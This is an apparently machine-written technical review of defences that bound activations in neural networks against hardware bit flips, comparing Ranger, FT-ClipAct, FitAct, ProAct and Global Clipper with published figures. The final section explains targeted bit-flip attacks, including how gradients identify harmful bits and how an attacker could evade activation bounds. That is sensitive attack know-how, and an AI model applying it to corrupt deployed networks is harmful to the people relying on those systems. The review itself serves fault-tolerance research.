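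Errors small enough to pass under Ranger's bounds can still change Dave's steering angle greatly, more because the output is in radians than because of the shape of the arctangent curve. The arctangent never enlarges an error numerically, since its slope is at most 1, but one radian is about 57 degrees. If the correct input to the arctangent is 0.1, the steering angle is 5.7 degrees. An error of 1 raises the input to 1.1 and the angle to 47.7 degrees. In a network that outputs degrees directly, the same error in the final value would change the angle by one degree.

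To test their explanation, the researchers trained a new version of Dave that outputs the steering angle in degrees. It steered more accurately, and Ranger protected it better. With Ranger, errors above 120 degrees occurred in 2.23 per cent of runs, compared with 4.01 per cent for the original. This supports their explanation, but a designer may have to change and retrain the network to get Ranger's full benefit.

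The paper's headline average for steering, which fell from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent, appears to include the new version of Dave instead of the original. The new version's unprotected rate was 22.54 per cent, and averaging that with Comma.ai's 24.98 per cent gives exactly 23.76. With the original Dave, the average would fall from 22.70 to 3.92 per cent.

### Two to five flips at once

A single particle strike can flip several bits, so Chen and colleagues also injected between two and five flips per run. They put the flips in randomly chosen values rather than all in one value, because this can corrupt more of the network. They expected Ranger to still work, since it checks every value at the protected points regardless of how many are faulty.

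| Networks | Average SDC rate without Ranger | Average SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet and ResNet | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Comma.ai and Dave | 58.38% | 6.97% |

Without protection, the failure rate rises quickly with the number of flips. If one flip has a 20 per cent chance of changing the answer, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five independent flips would change it on its own. With Ranger, the classifiers' failure rate stayed nearly constant as the number of flips rose, while the steering networks' failure rate kept rising, though more slowly than without protection. Each flip can leave a small error even after capping. A classifier can still rank the same class first after several such errors, but in a steering network they can add up to a noticeably wrong angle.

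Five flips are still far fewer than occur in tests that corrupt a whole memory. *FitAct* later reported experiments in which Ranger was weaker against faults in stored weights.

### Why tanh was not enough

Hong and colleagues had proposed replacing ReLU with tanh to protect networks against flipped bits in memory. Tanh limits every activation to between −1 and 1, which makes it a possible alternative to Ranger, so Chen and colleagues tested it against faults in calculations. They used only five of their eight networks because they had to train a new version of each one with tanh.

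The proposal changes nothing in networks that already used tanh, so it removed no failures there, whereas Ranger reduced them substantially. The remaining failures came from faults that occur after the tanh. Suppose max pooling follows a tanh layer and a fault changes a pooled value from 0.5 to 1,024.5. The next convolution spreads the error to many sums, and the next tanh turns most of them into nearly −1 or 1. Every value is now within its normal range, but many are wrong. Ranger would have reduced the pooled value to 1 before the convolution.

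Replacing ReLU with tanh helped networks that had used ReLU, but less than Ranger did. In the two steering networks, errors above 120 degrees still occurred in 4.76 to 9.48 per cent of runs with tanh, compared with 0 to 0.27 per cent with Ranger. The 0.27 per cent may not come from Ranger's standard setting, so the comparison may overstate Ranger's advantage. The new Dave reached exactly that figure only after the researchers had tightened its bounds below the observed maximum, which made it steer less accurately.

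## FitAct: a trained bound for every neuron

FitAct trains a separate upper bound for each neuron, whereas Ranger and FT-ClipAct apply the same bound to every neuron in a layer. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues posted *FitAct* in December 2021 and presented it at the DATE conference in 2022. Like FT-ClipAct, the method targets bit flips in stored weights and sets any activation above its bound to zero.

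A neuron computes one activation, so each position in each feature map of a convolutional layer is a separate neuron. By this count, VGG-16 has about 276,000 neurons for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10.

### Why one bound doesn't fit a whole layer

Ghavami and colleagues recorded the largest fault-free output of each neuron in VGG-16's second layer and found that these maxima varied widely. They saw the same pattern in other layers and networks. A single bound for a whole layer must be at least as high as the layer's largest maximum to leave every correct activation unchanged, so it is far too loose for most of the neurons.

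FitAct also flipped bits in two of VGG-16's early layers at a fault rate of 10^−5 and tried different bounds for the second layer. Lowering the bound improved accuracy under faults until accuracy without faults began to fall sharply. Even with a bound, the faulty network remained much less accurate than the fault-free one.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, whose activations normally peak at 2, 5 and 40. Each neuron adds a stored constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose also that a flipped bit in a neuron's bias raises its activation by 16.

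| Neuron | Normal maximum | Correct activation | Activation with the fault | Output, layer bound of 40 | Output, layer bound of 5 | Output, own bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

A single bound of 40 for the whole layer misses all three errors. A bound of 5 catches them, but it also sets C to 0 when there is no fault, because C's correct activation of 20 is above 5. With a separate bound for each neuron, A's error shrinks from 16 to 1 and B's from 16 to 3, and C works normally without a fault. C's error still gets through, because 36 is a plausible value for that neuron.

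### A cut-off that training can move

FitAct starts from FT-ClipAct's rule but gives each neuron i a bound of its own, λ_i, and outputs 0 for any activation above it.

FT-ClipAct's interval search needs many runs with injected faults for each bound, which makes it impractical for 276,000 bounds. Ghavami and colleagues wanted to use gradient descent instead, the standard way of training a network. Gradient descent calculates how the loss, a measure of the network's error on labelled examples, changes with each parameter. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

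Gradient descent can't train the bound of a hard cut-off. If an activation is 3, the output is 0 when the bound is below 3, and 3 otherwise. Moving the bound from 5 to 4.9 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for the next step. At a bound of exactly 3, the output jumps and the slope is undefined.

FitAct therefore replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth one, which the paper calls FitReLU:

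f_i(x) = max(0, x − x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ_i))))

The constant k controls how steeply the output falls near the bound. The paper doesn't give its value or sign and says only that the researchers set it by experiment. The sign matters a great deal, as these values for a bound of 5 show:

| Activation x | Output with k = 4 | Output with k = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.999 |
| 4.5 | 0.54 | 3.96 |
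| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 7.99995 | 0.00005 |

The printed formula works as intended only if k is negative. With a positive k, it removes small activations and passes large ones, which is the opposite of what FitAct is meant to do. The formula x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ_i))) with a positive k gives the intended curve for positive activations and is easier to read.

The smooth version also distorts correct activations near the bound. It halves an activation that equals its bound, and with k = −4 it reduces 4.5 to 3.96. Replacing ReLU with FitReLU can therefore change the network's accuracy even without faults. A steeper curve distorts fewer activations, but fewer are then close enough to the bound to produce a useful slope for training.

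### The second training stage

FitAct starts from a trained network and sets each neuron's bound to the largest activation the neuron produced on the training images. A second training stage then adjusts the bounds and keeps the weights and biases fixed.

Ghavami and colleagues first state the goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise R(λ) subject to A_0 − A(λ) < δ

Here R(λ) is the network's accuracy under faults, A(λ) is its accuracy without faults once the bounds are in place, and A_0 is its original accuracy. The designer chooses δ, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Measuring R(λ) would require fault injection throughout training. FitAct avoids this by looking for the lowest bounds that satisfy the constraint, since lower bounds catch more errors.

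They approximate this second problem by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + (ζ/N) Σ λ_i²

L_task is the original training loss, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with bounds of 2, 5 and 40, the penalty is ζ × (4 + 25 + 1,600)/3, or 543ζ. Lowering C's bound from 40 to 39 reduces it by about 26ζ, while lowering A's from 2 to 1 reduces it by only ζ. Lowering the largest bounds therefore reduces the penalty most. However, if the network needs C's strong activations to classify images correctly, L_task rises as C's bound falls, and training stops lowering the bound.

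The limit δ doesn't appear in this loss, so training can't guarantee that the network meets it. A designer has to measure the accuracy afterwards and reduce ζ if accuracy has fallen too far. FitAct also needs labelled training images, which the buyer of a finished network may not have. The extra training takes less than 7 per cent of the original training time.

### Results with faults in memory

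Ghavami and colleagues tested ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They stored the parameters as 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 integer bits and flipped random bits at fault rates from 10^−7 to 3 × 10^−5.

The flips could also hit the bounds, which makes the test fairer because a method that stores more bounds exposes more memory to faults. At a fault rate of 3 × 10^−6, VGG-16 would have about 27 flipped bits among its 276,000 bounds. A flip can raise a neuron's bound, which weakens its protection, or lower it, which can erase the neuron's correct activations.

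At that rate on CIFAR-10, FitAct kept much more accuracy than FT-ClipAct:

| Network | Accuracy without faults | FitAct at 3 × 10^−6 | FT-ClipAct at 3 × 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.03% | 84.81% | 52.47% |
| VGG-16 | 93.57% | 90.28% | 61.63% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate. VGG-16's accuracy dropped significantly at fault rates above 10^−7 with Ranger and above 10^−6 with FT-ClipAct. *FitAct* describes the network's accuracy under its own method as acceptable even at 10^−5, while the unprotected network's accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

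The number format probably contributed to FitAct's large lead. In a 32-bit float, harmful flips produce enormous values that even a loose bound catches. In this fixed-point format, many flips cause moderate errors, which a tighter bound for each neuron can catch even when a layer-wide bound misses them.

### Why Ranger did well in its own tests

These results are consistent with the earlier ones for Ranger because the two experiments simulated very different faults. Chen and colleagues flipped at most five bits per run, all in computed values. The usual CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 has about 14.7 million weights, or 470 million bits, so a fault rate of 3 × 10^−6 means about 1,400 flips at once. Half of the bits in each number are sign or integer bits, so around 700 weights would change by at least 1, when most weights in the network are much smaller than 1. Each changed weight can corrupt a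 whole feature map.

According to Ghavami and colleagues, Ranger fails here because it cuts a faulty value to a large positive bound, which still spreads through the network. One such value among many thousands does little harm. With hundreds of faulty weights, however, Ranger can fill entire feature maps with the layer's maximum, whereas zeroing the faulty values sets those maps to zero.

Observed maxima can still be useful bounds when faults occur in memory. Geissler and colleagues, who include one of Ranger's authors, found range limits highly reliable against memory faults in a floating-point format. But they injected far fewer flips per run, and the floating-point format made harmful flips easier to catch.

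### ProAct: separate bounds only in the last hidden layer

ProAct, a method from 2024, also uses trained bounds, but far fewer than FitAct. Ahmadilivani, who developed ProAct with four colleagues, describes it in his doctoral thesis, *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Ahmadilivani first tested whether FitAct had found the lowest usable bounds by training an AlexNet's FitAct bounds further, one layer at a time, with a stronger penalty. The bounds fell without reducing the network's fault-free accuracy, and the network then withstood faults better. Ahmadilivani concludes that training all the bounds at once, as FitAct does, doesn't find the best values.

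The researchers also compared AlexNet's activations without faults and at a fault rate of 3 × 10^−5. The activations looked similar in the early layers and diverged towards the end of the network. The researchers concluded that one bound per layer is enough early on and that separate bounds for each neuron matter most in the last hidden layer. Using separate bounds only in that layer reduces the number of bounds for VGG-16 from about 276,000 to about 2,060. The smooth cut-off is algebraically the same as FitAct's, so the printed formula also needs a negative k.

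ProAct trains the bounds in one layer at a time, from the last hidden layer back to the first. It uses knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. The original network, with ordinary ReLUs and no faults, serves as the model to imitate, and only the bounds in the new network change. The loss has three parts:

L = L_KD + L_ce + γR(λ)

L_KD measures how far the class probabilities of the two networks differ, and L_ce penalises wrong labels. R(λ) penalises large bounds, and γ sets the strength of that penalty. Training takes 50 passes through the data for the last hidden layer and 20 for each earlier layer. The thesis calls this comparable to FitAct's 150 passes, but a network with thirteen hidden layers would need 290.

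### A second comparison, with a smaller gap

Ahmadilivani and colleagues reimplemented Ranger, FT-ClipAct and FitAct and tested them alongside ProAct. They used the same kinds of network, two image datasets and fixed-point format as Ghavami and colleagues, and again exposed the bounds to faults. They averaged 500 runs at each fault rate. The figures below are losses in percentage points from each network's original accuracy, including any loss caused by the bounds themselves.

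| Network and images | Fault rate | FT-ClipAct | FitAct | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10^−6 | 7.67 | 4.34 | 2.52 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10^−6 | 3.19 | 2.61 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10^−6 | 9.09 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10^−7 | 7.89 | 6.31 | 5.28 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 10^−7 | 6.74 | 6.34 | 4.40 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10^−7 | 12.75 | 11.24 | 9.37 |

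In the new tests, FitAct beat FT-ClipAct in every case, as Ghavami and colleagues had found, but usually by much less. Both papers report results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a fault rate of 3 × 10^−6. FitAct's accuracy loss was similar in both, at 3.29 points in the original paper and 2.61 in the new tests, but FT-ClipAct's was 31.94 points in the original paper and only 3.19 in the new tests.

Ghavami and colleagues may not have tuned FT-ClipAct's thresholds. *FitAct* describes the earlier methods as setting each layer's bound to its largest observed activation. FT-ClipAct starts with those values, but Hoang and colleagues then lower each threshold with their interval search. If the comparison left out that search, much of FitAct's reported lead came from comparing trained bounds with untuned ones. Each team also trained its own networks, which may account for part of the difference.

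The new tests also have weaknesses. Ahmadilivani helped develop ProAct, and the table includes only fault rates at which ProAct's accuracy loss stayed below 5 points on CIFAR-10 or 10 points on CIFAR-100. His team also tuned FT-ClipAct on only 1,000 images because the search was slow. The resulting thresholds lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.69 points before any fault occurred, more than half of FT-ClipAct's total accuracy loss. The thesis's headline claim that ProAct improves resilience by up to 6.4 times comes from this case.

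ProAct's lead over FitAct is smaller, ranging from 0.11 to 1.94 points. This result shows that, at least on these tasks, a network can do without a separate bound for most of its neurons. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of ProAct's three changes, which are using fewer bounds, training them in a different order and using a different loss.

Ranger was again the weakest method, although the thesis describes it as zeroing out-of-range values instead of saturating them. If the researchers implemented it that way, its loose bounds alone were enough to put it behind FT-ClipAct. They also tried a version of Ranger with a separate bound for each neuron, set at the neuron's observed maximum, and the thesis ranks Ranger last without exempting this version. This suggests that separate bounds help mainly when training also lowers them.

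None of the methods kept accuracy high at the highest fault rates. At those rates, faulty weights affect neurons throughout the network, and zeroing oversized activations does not restore their correct values.

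## Global Clipper: bounds inside attention blocks

Global Clipper adds bounds to a transformer's linear layers, which output weighted sums without applying an activation function. Ranger, FT-ClipAct and FitAct set their bounds mainly at activation functions such as ReLU. In a transformer, a faulty value can spread widely before it reaches an activation function. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) found that bounds at activation functions often did little for object-detection transformers, which locate and label objects in images.

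### How attention spreads an error

A vision transformer represents an image as a set of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position in the image. In an attention block, linear layers compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. The block compares each position's query with the keys of all positions and uses the resulting scores to mix the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

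Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a list of scores z into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If a flipped bit changes one number in a position's value vector to 10^30, another position that gives this vector an attention weight of 0.01 receives an error of 10^28. Every position gives every other position some weight, so a single flip can corrupt the whole image. A 3 × 3 convolution would spread the same error to only nine positions of each feature map in the next layer.

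The network then adds the block's output to its input and applies layer normalisation, which subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If one number in a vector of 256 is vastly larger than the rest, it becomes about 16 and the other 255 all become about −0.06, regardless of their original values. This erases the vector's information about the image and leaves no enormous numbers. The next ReLU comes after this step, so a bound there can't recover the lost information.

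Syed and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the DINO-DETR detector by flipping a high-order bit in a linear layer inside an attention block. The layer's values moved far from their fault-free positions when only the activation layers had bounds, but stayed close when the linear layer itself had one. This was an illustration on sample images, and the flips did not necessarily change what the network detected.

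### Why a bound on softmax doesn't help much

Bounding the output of softmax, the one non-linear function inside the attention block, is a poor way to catch faults because the output always lies between 0 and 1, even when the inputs are badly wrong. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fault raises the third score to 1,000, the weights become 0, 0 and 1. An upper bound of 1 would not catch this error. A bound of 0.9 would, but it would also erase correct weights whenever the network rightly concentrates on one position.

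Syed and colleagues say only that softmax can't be restricted like ReLU without harming the block's function and accuracy. But Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, restricted it by zeroing any output outside 0 to 1. This check can catch a fault in softmax's own arithmetic, such as the final division, but it misses a corrupted score from an earlier layer.

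Xue and colleagues also found that protecting only the non-linear functions has limits. They tested four 8-bit image classifiers with bounds on softmax and on GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. At a fault rate of 2 × 10^−8 in the calculations, three of the four had almost no accuracy left. They protected the linear layers with checksums, which compare sums over a matrix product with their expected values. With both bounds and checksums, the networks mostly kept their accuracy even when the unprotected versions lost more than 50 per cent.

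### The rule and the four linear layers

Global Clipper applies the zeroing rule with an extra condition:

clip(x) = 0 if x < B_lower, if x > B_upper, or if x is infinite or "not a number"; otherwise x

A linear layer can produce negative numbers, so its lower bound can't be 0. A test for values that are too high or too low would miss NaN ("not a number") because every such comparison with it is false, so NaN needs its own condition.

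Global Clipper finds its bounds by profiling, as Ranger does. It keeps the bounds at the activation layers and adds one pair for each linear layer in the attention blocks. Syed and colleagues also tested Global Ranger, which has bounds in the same places but saturates out-of-range values.

DINO-DETR uses a cheaper form of attention from Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*. Each position looks at only a small set of points around a reference point, so an error reaches fewer positions at once, though later blocks can spread it further. The attention block has four linear layers:

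1. The sampling-offset layer chooses the points to look at.
2. The attention-weight layer gives each point a score, which softmax turns into a weight.
3. The value projection computes the values that the block samples at those points.
4. The output projection turns the weighted sum of these values into the block's output.

DINO-DETR has six encoder blocks, which analyse the image, and six decoder blocks, which produce the detections. Global Clipper therefore adds bounds to 48 linear layers.

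### Experiments and the measure of faulty detections

Syed and colleagues tested DINO-DETR and a faster relative, Lite-DETR, and compared them with two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from two sets of road scenes, KITTI and BDD100K. Across more than 64 experiments, they ran the networks about 3.3 million times, flipping one or ten bits per run in either computed values or weights. All numbers were 32-bit.

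*Global Clipper* measures faulty detections, the share of images in which a fault changes the number of false or missed objects or produces infinity or "not a number". This measure builds on *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a paper on object detectors, and counts ghost objects, which are detections of things that aren't there. The usual accuracy score, AP50, combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A correct box must overlap the true one by at least 50 per cent. AP50 can miss ghost objects that the detector reports with low confidence.

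The researchers flipped only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits, so their rates are higher than random flips across all 32 bits would produce. If flips in the fraction bits were harmless, a rate of 6 per cent in these tests would correspond to about 1.7 per cent for random flips.

### Results for DINO-DETR

The table gives the share of faulty detections after a single flip. "Clipper" is the paper's name for FT-ClipAct's zeroing at activation layers. Syed and colleagues don't mention lowering its thresholds with the interval search, so they may have tested an untuned version.

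| Images and location of the fault | No protection | Ranger | Clipper | Global Ranger | Global Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, computed values | 6.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| KITTI, weights | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BDD100K, computed values | 5.7% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K, weights | 8.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Bounding only the activation layers made almost no difference, while bounding the linear layers removed nearly all failures from faults in computed values. Zeroing out-of-range values and saturating them worked about equally well here, although which is better is disputed for other networks.

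With Global Clipper, faults in weights still made up to 2.8 per cent of inferences faulty, although the paper's abstract claims a reduction to 0 per cent. A linear layer applies the same weights at every position, so a corrupted weight can push the same element of every vector out of range. Global Clipper then sets that element to 0 across the whole image. After a fault in a computed value, it usually has to set only one element to 0 at one position.

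Weight faults reduced AP50 on KITTI from 86.9 to 81.6, and Global Clipper restored it to 87.0. On BDD100K, weight faults reduced AP50 from 65.9 to 62.2. Global Ranger brought it back to 65.8, but Global Clipper only to 65.1. When the faults were in computed values, AP50 with Global Clipper was also 65.1, even though almost no faulty detections remained. Global Clipper may therefore have lowered accuracy slightly by zeroing some correct values.

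### Why Lite-DETR needed a hybrid

That cost was far larger in Lite-DETR. The following AP50 scores are for single flips in computed values:

| Condition | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Fault, no protection | 73.0 | 81.5 |
| Fault, Global Ranger or Global Clipper | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Fault, Global Hybrid Clipper | 75.0 | 85.7 |

Bounding all the linear layers made the detector much less accurate than leaving it unprotected. The flips alone lowered accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.1 points, so the bounds must have altered many correct values.

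Syed and colleagues solved the problem with Global Hybrid Clipper, which sets out-of-bounds values to zero at the activation layers but to the nearest bound at the linear layers, so that correct values outside a linear layer's bounds aren't erased. On COCO, faulty detections caused by bit flips in computed values fell from 4.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent according to the paper's text, or 0.9 per cent according to its chart. Those caused by flips in weights fell from 7.2 to 1.8 per cent.

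The paper attributes the difference between the two detectors to Lite-DETR's architecture but doesn't explain the mechanism. Lite-DETR uses key-aware deformable attention, which samples keys as well as values at the chosen points (*Lite DETR*, 2023). Lite-DETR's linear layers may produce correct values beyond the profiled bounds more often than the other detector's, which would explain why saturating them helps.

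The published numbers are not enough to settle the question. The chart has a single bar for Global Ranger and Global Clipper, which suggests that saturating everywhere failed too. Zeroing only at the activation layers also cut AP50 on COCO to 55.5, but the hybrid reached 75.0 even though it zeroes at those layers too. Ordinary Ranger, which doesn't bound linear layers, had already reduced faulty detections on COCO from 4.5 to 1.2 per cent, so the hybrid added little protection against faults in computed values.

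These results also show a weakness in the measure of faulty detections. On COCO, the global version had a rate of only 2.3 per cent for flips in computed values, even though AP50 had dropped by almost 20 points. The researchers apparently compared each protected network with its own fault-free output, so the measure left out any accuracy lost to the bounds themselves. A designer who relied on this measure alone could choose a bound that stops faults but makes the detector much less accurate.

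### Which of the four layers need bounds

Each added bound takes some computing time, so the researchers tested whether fewer would be enough. They flipped one bit in the sampling-offset layer, the first of the four, and switched on different combinations of bounds. The activation-layer bounds stayed on throughout.

| Linear layers with bounds | Faulty detections |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Sampling offsets | 11% |
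| Sampling offsets, attention weights and value projection | 8% |
| Output projection | 2% |
| Value and output projections | 1% |
| All four | 1% |

Bounds on the value and output projections worked as well as bounds on all four layers, and a bound on the output projection alone worked almost as well. The output projection is the last layer in the block, so a check there can stop an error before it leaves the block. Oddly, a bound on the sampling-offset layer, where the fault occurred, hardly helped. Perhaps the software flipped the bit after that layer's check had run, but the paper doesn't explain the result. The experiment tested faults in only one of the four layers.

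Sun and colleagues later found similarly that, in language models, a linear layer needs its own bound if its output reaches the next linear layer without passing through an activation function or scaling step. The value and output projections meet this condition, but the query and key projections do not, because the attention calculation scales their results down.

### Faults outside the attention layers

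In the main tests on transformers, Syed and colleagues injected faults only into the linear layers of the attention blocks, the same layers where Global Clipper adds its bounds. Transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after the attention block. Inside them, Global Clipper checks only the activation function between the linear layers. Xue and colleagues found that the feed-forward part of their image classifiers was the most fragile, while softmax made the attention part less sensitive.

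The choice of fault locations also weakens the paper's claim that transformers resist bit flips better than convolutional networks. The researchers injected faults into the convolutional layers of YOLOv3 and SSD. DINO-DETR also begins with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, but they injected no faults into those layers. In addition, the transformers had the new bounds on their linear layers, while the convolutional detectors had bounds only at their activation functions.

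Sun and colleagues injected faults into both the attention and the feed-forward layers of seven language models. Syed and colleagues had published neither code for Global Clipper nor measurements of its computing overhead, so Sun's team rebuilt it to test its protection. The average SDC rate was 2.61 per cent with Global Clipper and 2.83 per cent with Ranger. Sun's team attributed the remaining failures to unprotected linear layers in the feed-forward part. Their own method, FT2, saturates the outputs of critical layers in both the attention and feed-forward parts and had an average SDC rate of 0.25 per cent.

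## Attacks that choose which bits to flip

Researchers tested Ranger, FT-ClipAct, FitAct and Global Clipper mainly against random flips. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs to find only a few that do harm despite these defenses.

### One flip in a floating-point network

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how many of a network's parameters (its weights, biases and other trained numbers) an attacker could exploit with a single flip. They studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They flipped one bit at a time and measured the accuracy. If A_0 is the accuracy before the flip and A_f the accuracy after it, they called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits gave

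(A_0 − A_f) / A_0 > 0.1

A network with 80 per cent accuracy would have to fall below 72 per cent.

For the eight networks that classify digits, the researchers tried flipping every bit. Doing the same for VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters. This can only underestimate the number of vulnerable parameters.

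In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40 and 51 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable. The share is close to half because ReLU blocks most of the damage from negative weights. The remaining network used PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and 99 per cent of its parameters were vulnerable.

An attacker who knows the weights can pick a vulnerable one and cause serious damage every time. Random flips are less reliable. In VGG16, flipping the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen parameter caused serious damage 42 per cent of the time. Flipping any of the parameter's 32 bits at random would do so about 1.3 per cent of the time.

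The attacker may not need the victim's own weights. Companies often take a public network, keep its early layers unchanged and retrain the rest for a new task. When Hong and colleagues did this with VGG16 and ResNet50, every vulnerable parameter they found in the unchanged layers was also vulnerable in the new network.

### Limited activations and 8-bit weights as defences

Hong and colleagues then tried activation functions with an upper limit. ReLU6 works like ReLU but caps its output at 6. Their ReLU-A caps it at the highest activation observed in each layer, which is essentially the rule Ranger later adopted.

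| Network | Activation function | Retrained | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | ReLU | – | 98.13% | 50.2% |
| Digit classifier | Tanh | Yes | 97.25% | 2.3% |
| Digit classifier | ReLU6 | Yes | 98.16% | 1.4% |
| Digit classifier | ReLU6 | No | 95.71% | 2.4% |
| AlexNet | ReLU | – | 56.52% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | No | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | ReLU-A | No | 56.52% | 5.3% |
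| VGG16 | ReLU | – | 64.28% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | No | 38.58% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | ReLU-A | No | 64.28% | 12.1% |

A fixed cap of 6 made AlexNet and VGG16 much less accurate, because many of their correct activations are higher than 6. Caps at the observed maxima did not reduce accuracy, and they cut the number of vulnerable parameters by 89 per cent in AlexNet and 70 per cent in VGG16. That would be a large improvement against random flips, but 12 per cent of VGG16's 138 million parameters, or about 17 million, remained vulnerable, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. Tanh did well on the small digit classifier, though the later Ranger paper found that it gives no protection against faults that occur after it.

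Some of the remaining vulnerable parameters are in the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace. In AlexNet that layer holds about 7 per cent of all parameters, so it could account for most of the vulnerable ones that remained. In VGG16 it holds only 3 per cent, so most of the remaining vulnerable parameters must have been in capped layers, where errors no larger than a normal activation were enough to do serious damage.

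Low-precision weights gave even better protection in the same study. Storing the parameters of LeNet-5, another digit classifier, as 8-bit integers reduced the vulnerable share from 49 per cent to zero and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Restricting weights to −1 or 1 left 1 per cent vulnerable. Hong and colleagues' main reservation was that retraining a large model can take a week on a supercomputing cluster. Retraining is often unnecessary, since many trained networks can be converted to 8 bits directly with little loss of accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the researchers never flipped more than one bit at a time.

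### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

A few well-chosen flips can make an 8-bit network useless too. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. That is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

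ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each failed after a median of 11 flips over five attempts, and AlexNet failed after a median of 17, out of 489 million bits. On CIFAR-10, networks with 4-bit or 6-bit weights were not consistently harder to attack than those with 8-bit weights. The floating-point version of ResNet-18 failed after a single flip of the top exponent bit in a randomly chosen weight.

Rakin and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the network's weights and has a small sample of images, 256 in the ImageNet tests. The attacker doesn't need the training data or the correct labels, because the network's predictions before the attack can serve as labels.

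### How gradients reveal harmful bits

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to lower it, and an attacker can use the same slope to find changes that raise it. If a weight w changes by a small amount Δw, the loss L changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

The first factor is the gradient, or slope, for that weight. The second factor depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit weight with scale factor s, flipping bit k changes the weight by s × 2^k, where k runs from 0 to 7.

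If s is 0.004, flipping the top bit changes the weight by about 0.5. The loss then changes by about 1.5 if the slope is 3, but by only 0.0005 if the slope is 0.001. The 100 random flips had almost no effect because most weights have small slopes and most bits change a weight only slightly. The direction of the change also matters, because a flip can move a sensitive weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

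The formula is exact only for very small changes, and flipping a high-order bit makes a large one. Each flip also changes the gradients of all the other weights. An attacker therefore can't use gradients to identify a complete set of harmful bits in advance, but can use them to narrow millions of candidates to a few worth checking.

### Why errors within the normal range add up

These flips do damage by causing many moderate errors that push in the same direction, not by making any one weight enormous. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 activations, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05, and each activation is wrong by 0.1. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically wrong by about 0.05. If they all push the sum the same way, it is wrong by 0.5. A gradient-guided search favours flips whose errors add up in this way, and the next layers can enlarge the error further.

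Rakin and colleagues tested this explanation on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced the network's accuracy to 10 per cent, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85 per cent, as expected if errors grow as they pass through the network. They warn that the explanation may be too simple for other designs, such as ResNets, where the most harmful bits were spread more evenly over the layers.

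Bounding the weights can't stop this attack because the altered 8-bit weights stay within their normal range. Bounding activations might stop part of it if the errors push some activations past their usual maximum, but an attacker who knew the bounds could look for flips that keep activations below them. Rakin and colleagues didn't test bounding activations. They tried training a network on chosen bit flips, but this didn't help because too many other harmful bits remained.

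### Scale factors and biases

Quantised networks also depend on scale factors, in addition to their 8-bit weights. A layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds up the products in a 32-bit total. It then divides the total by a scale factor, rounds the result and clips it to the range −128 to 127, so the next layer again receives 8-bit numbers. The same scale factor can apply to an entire layer.

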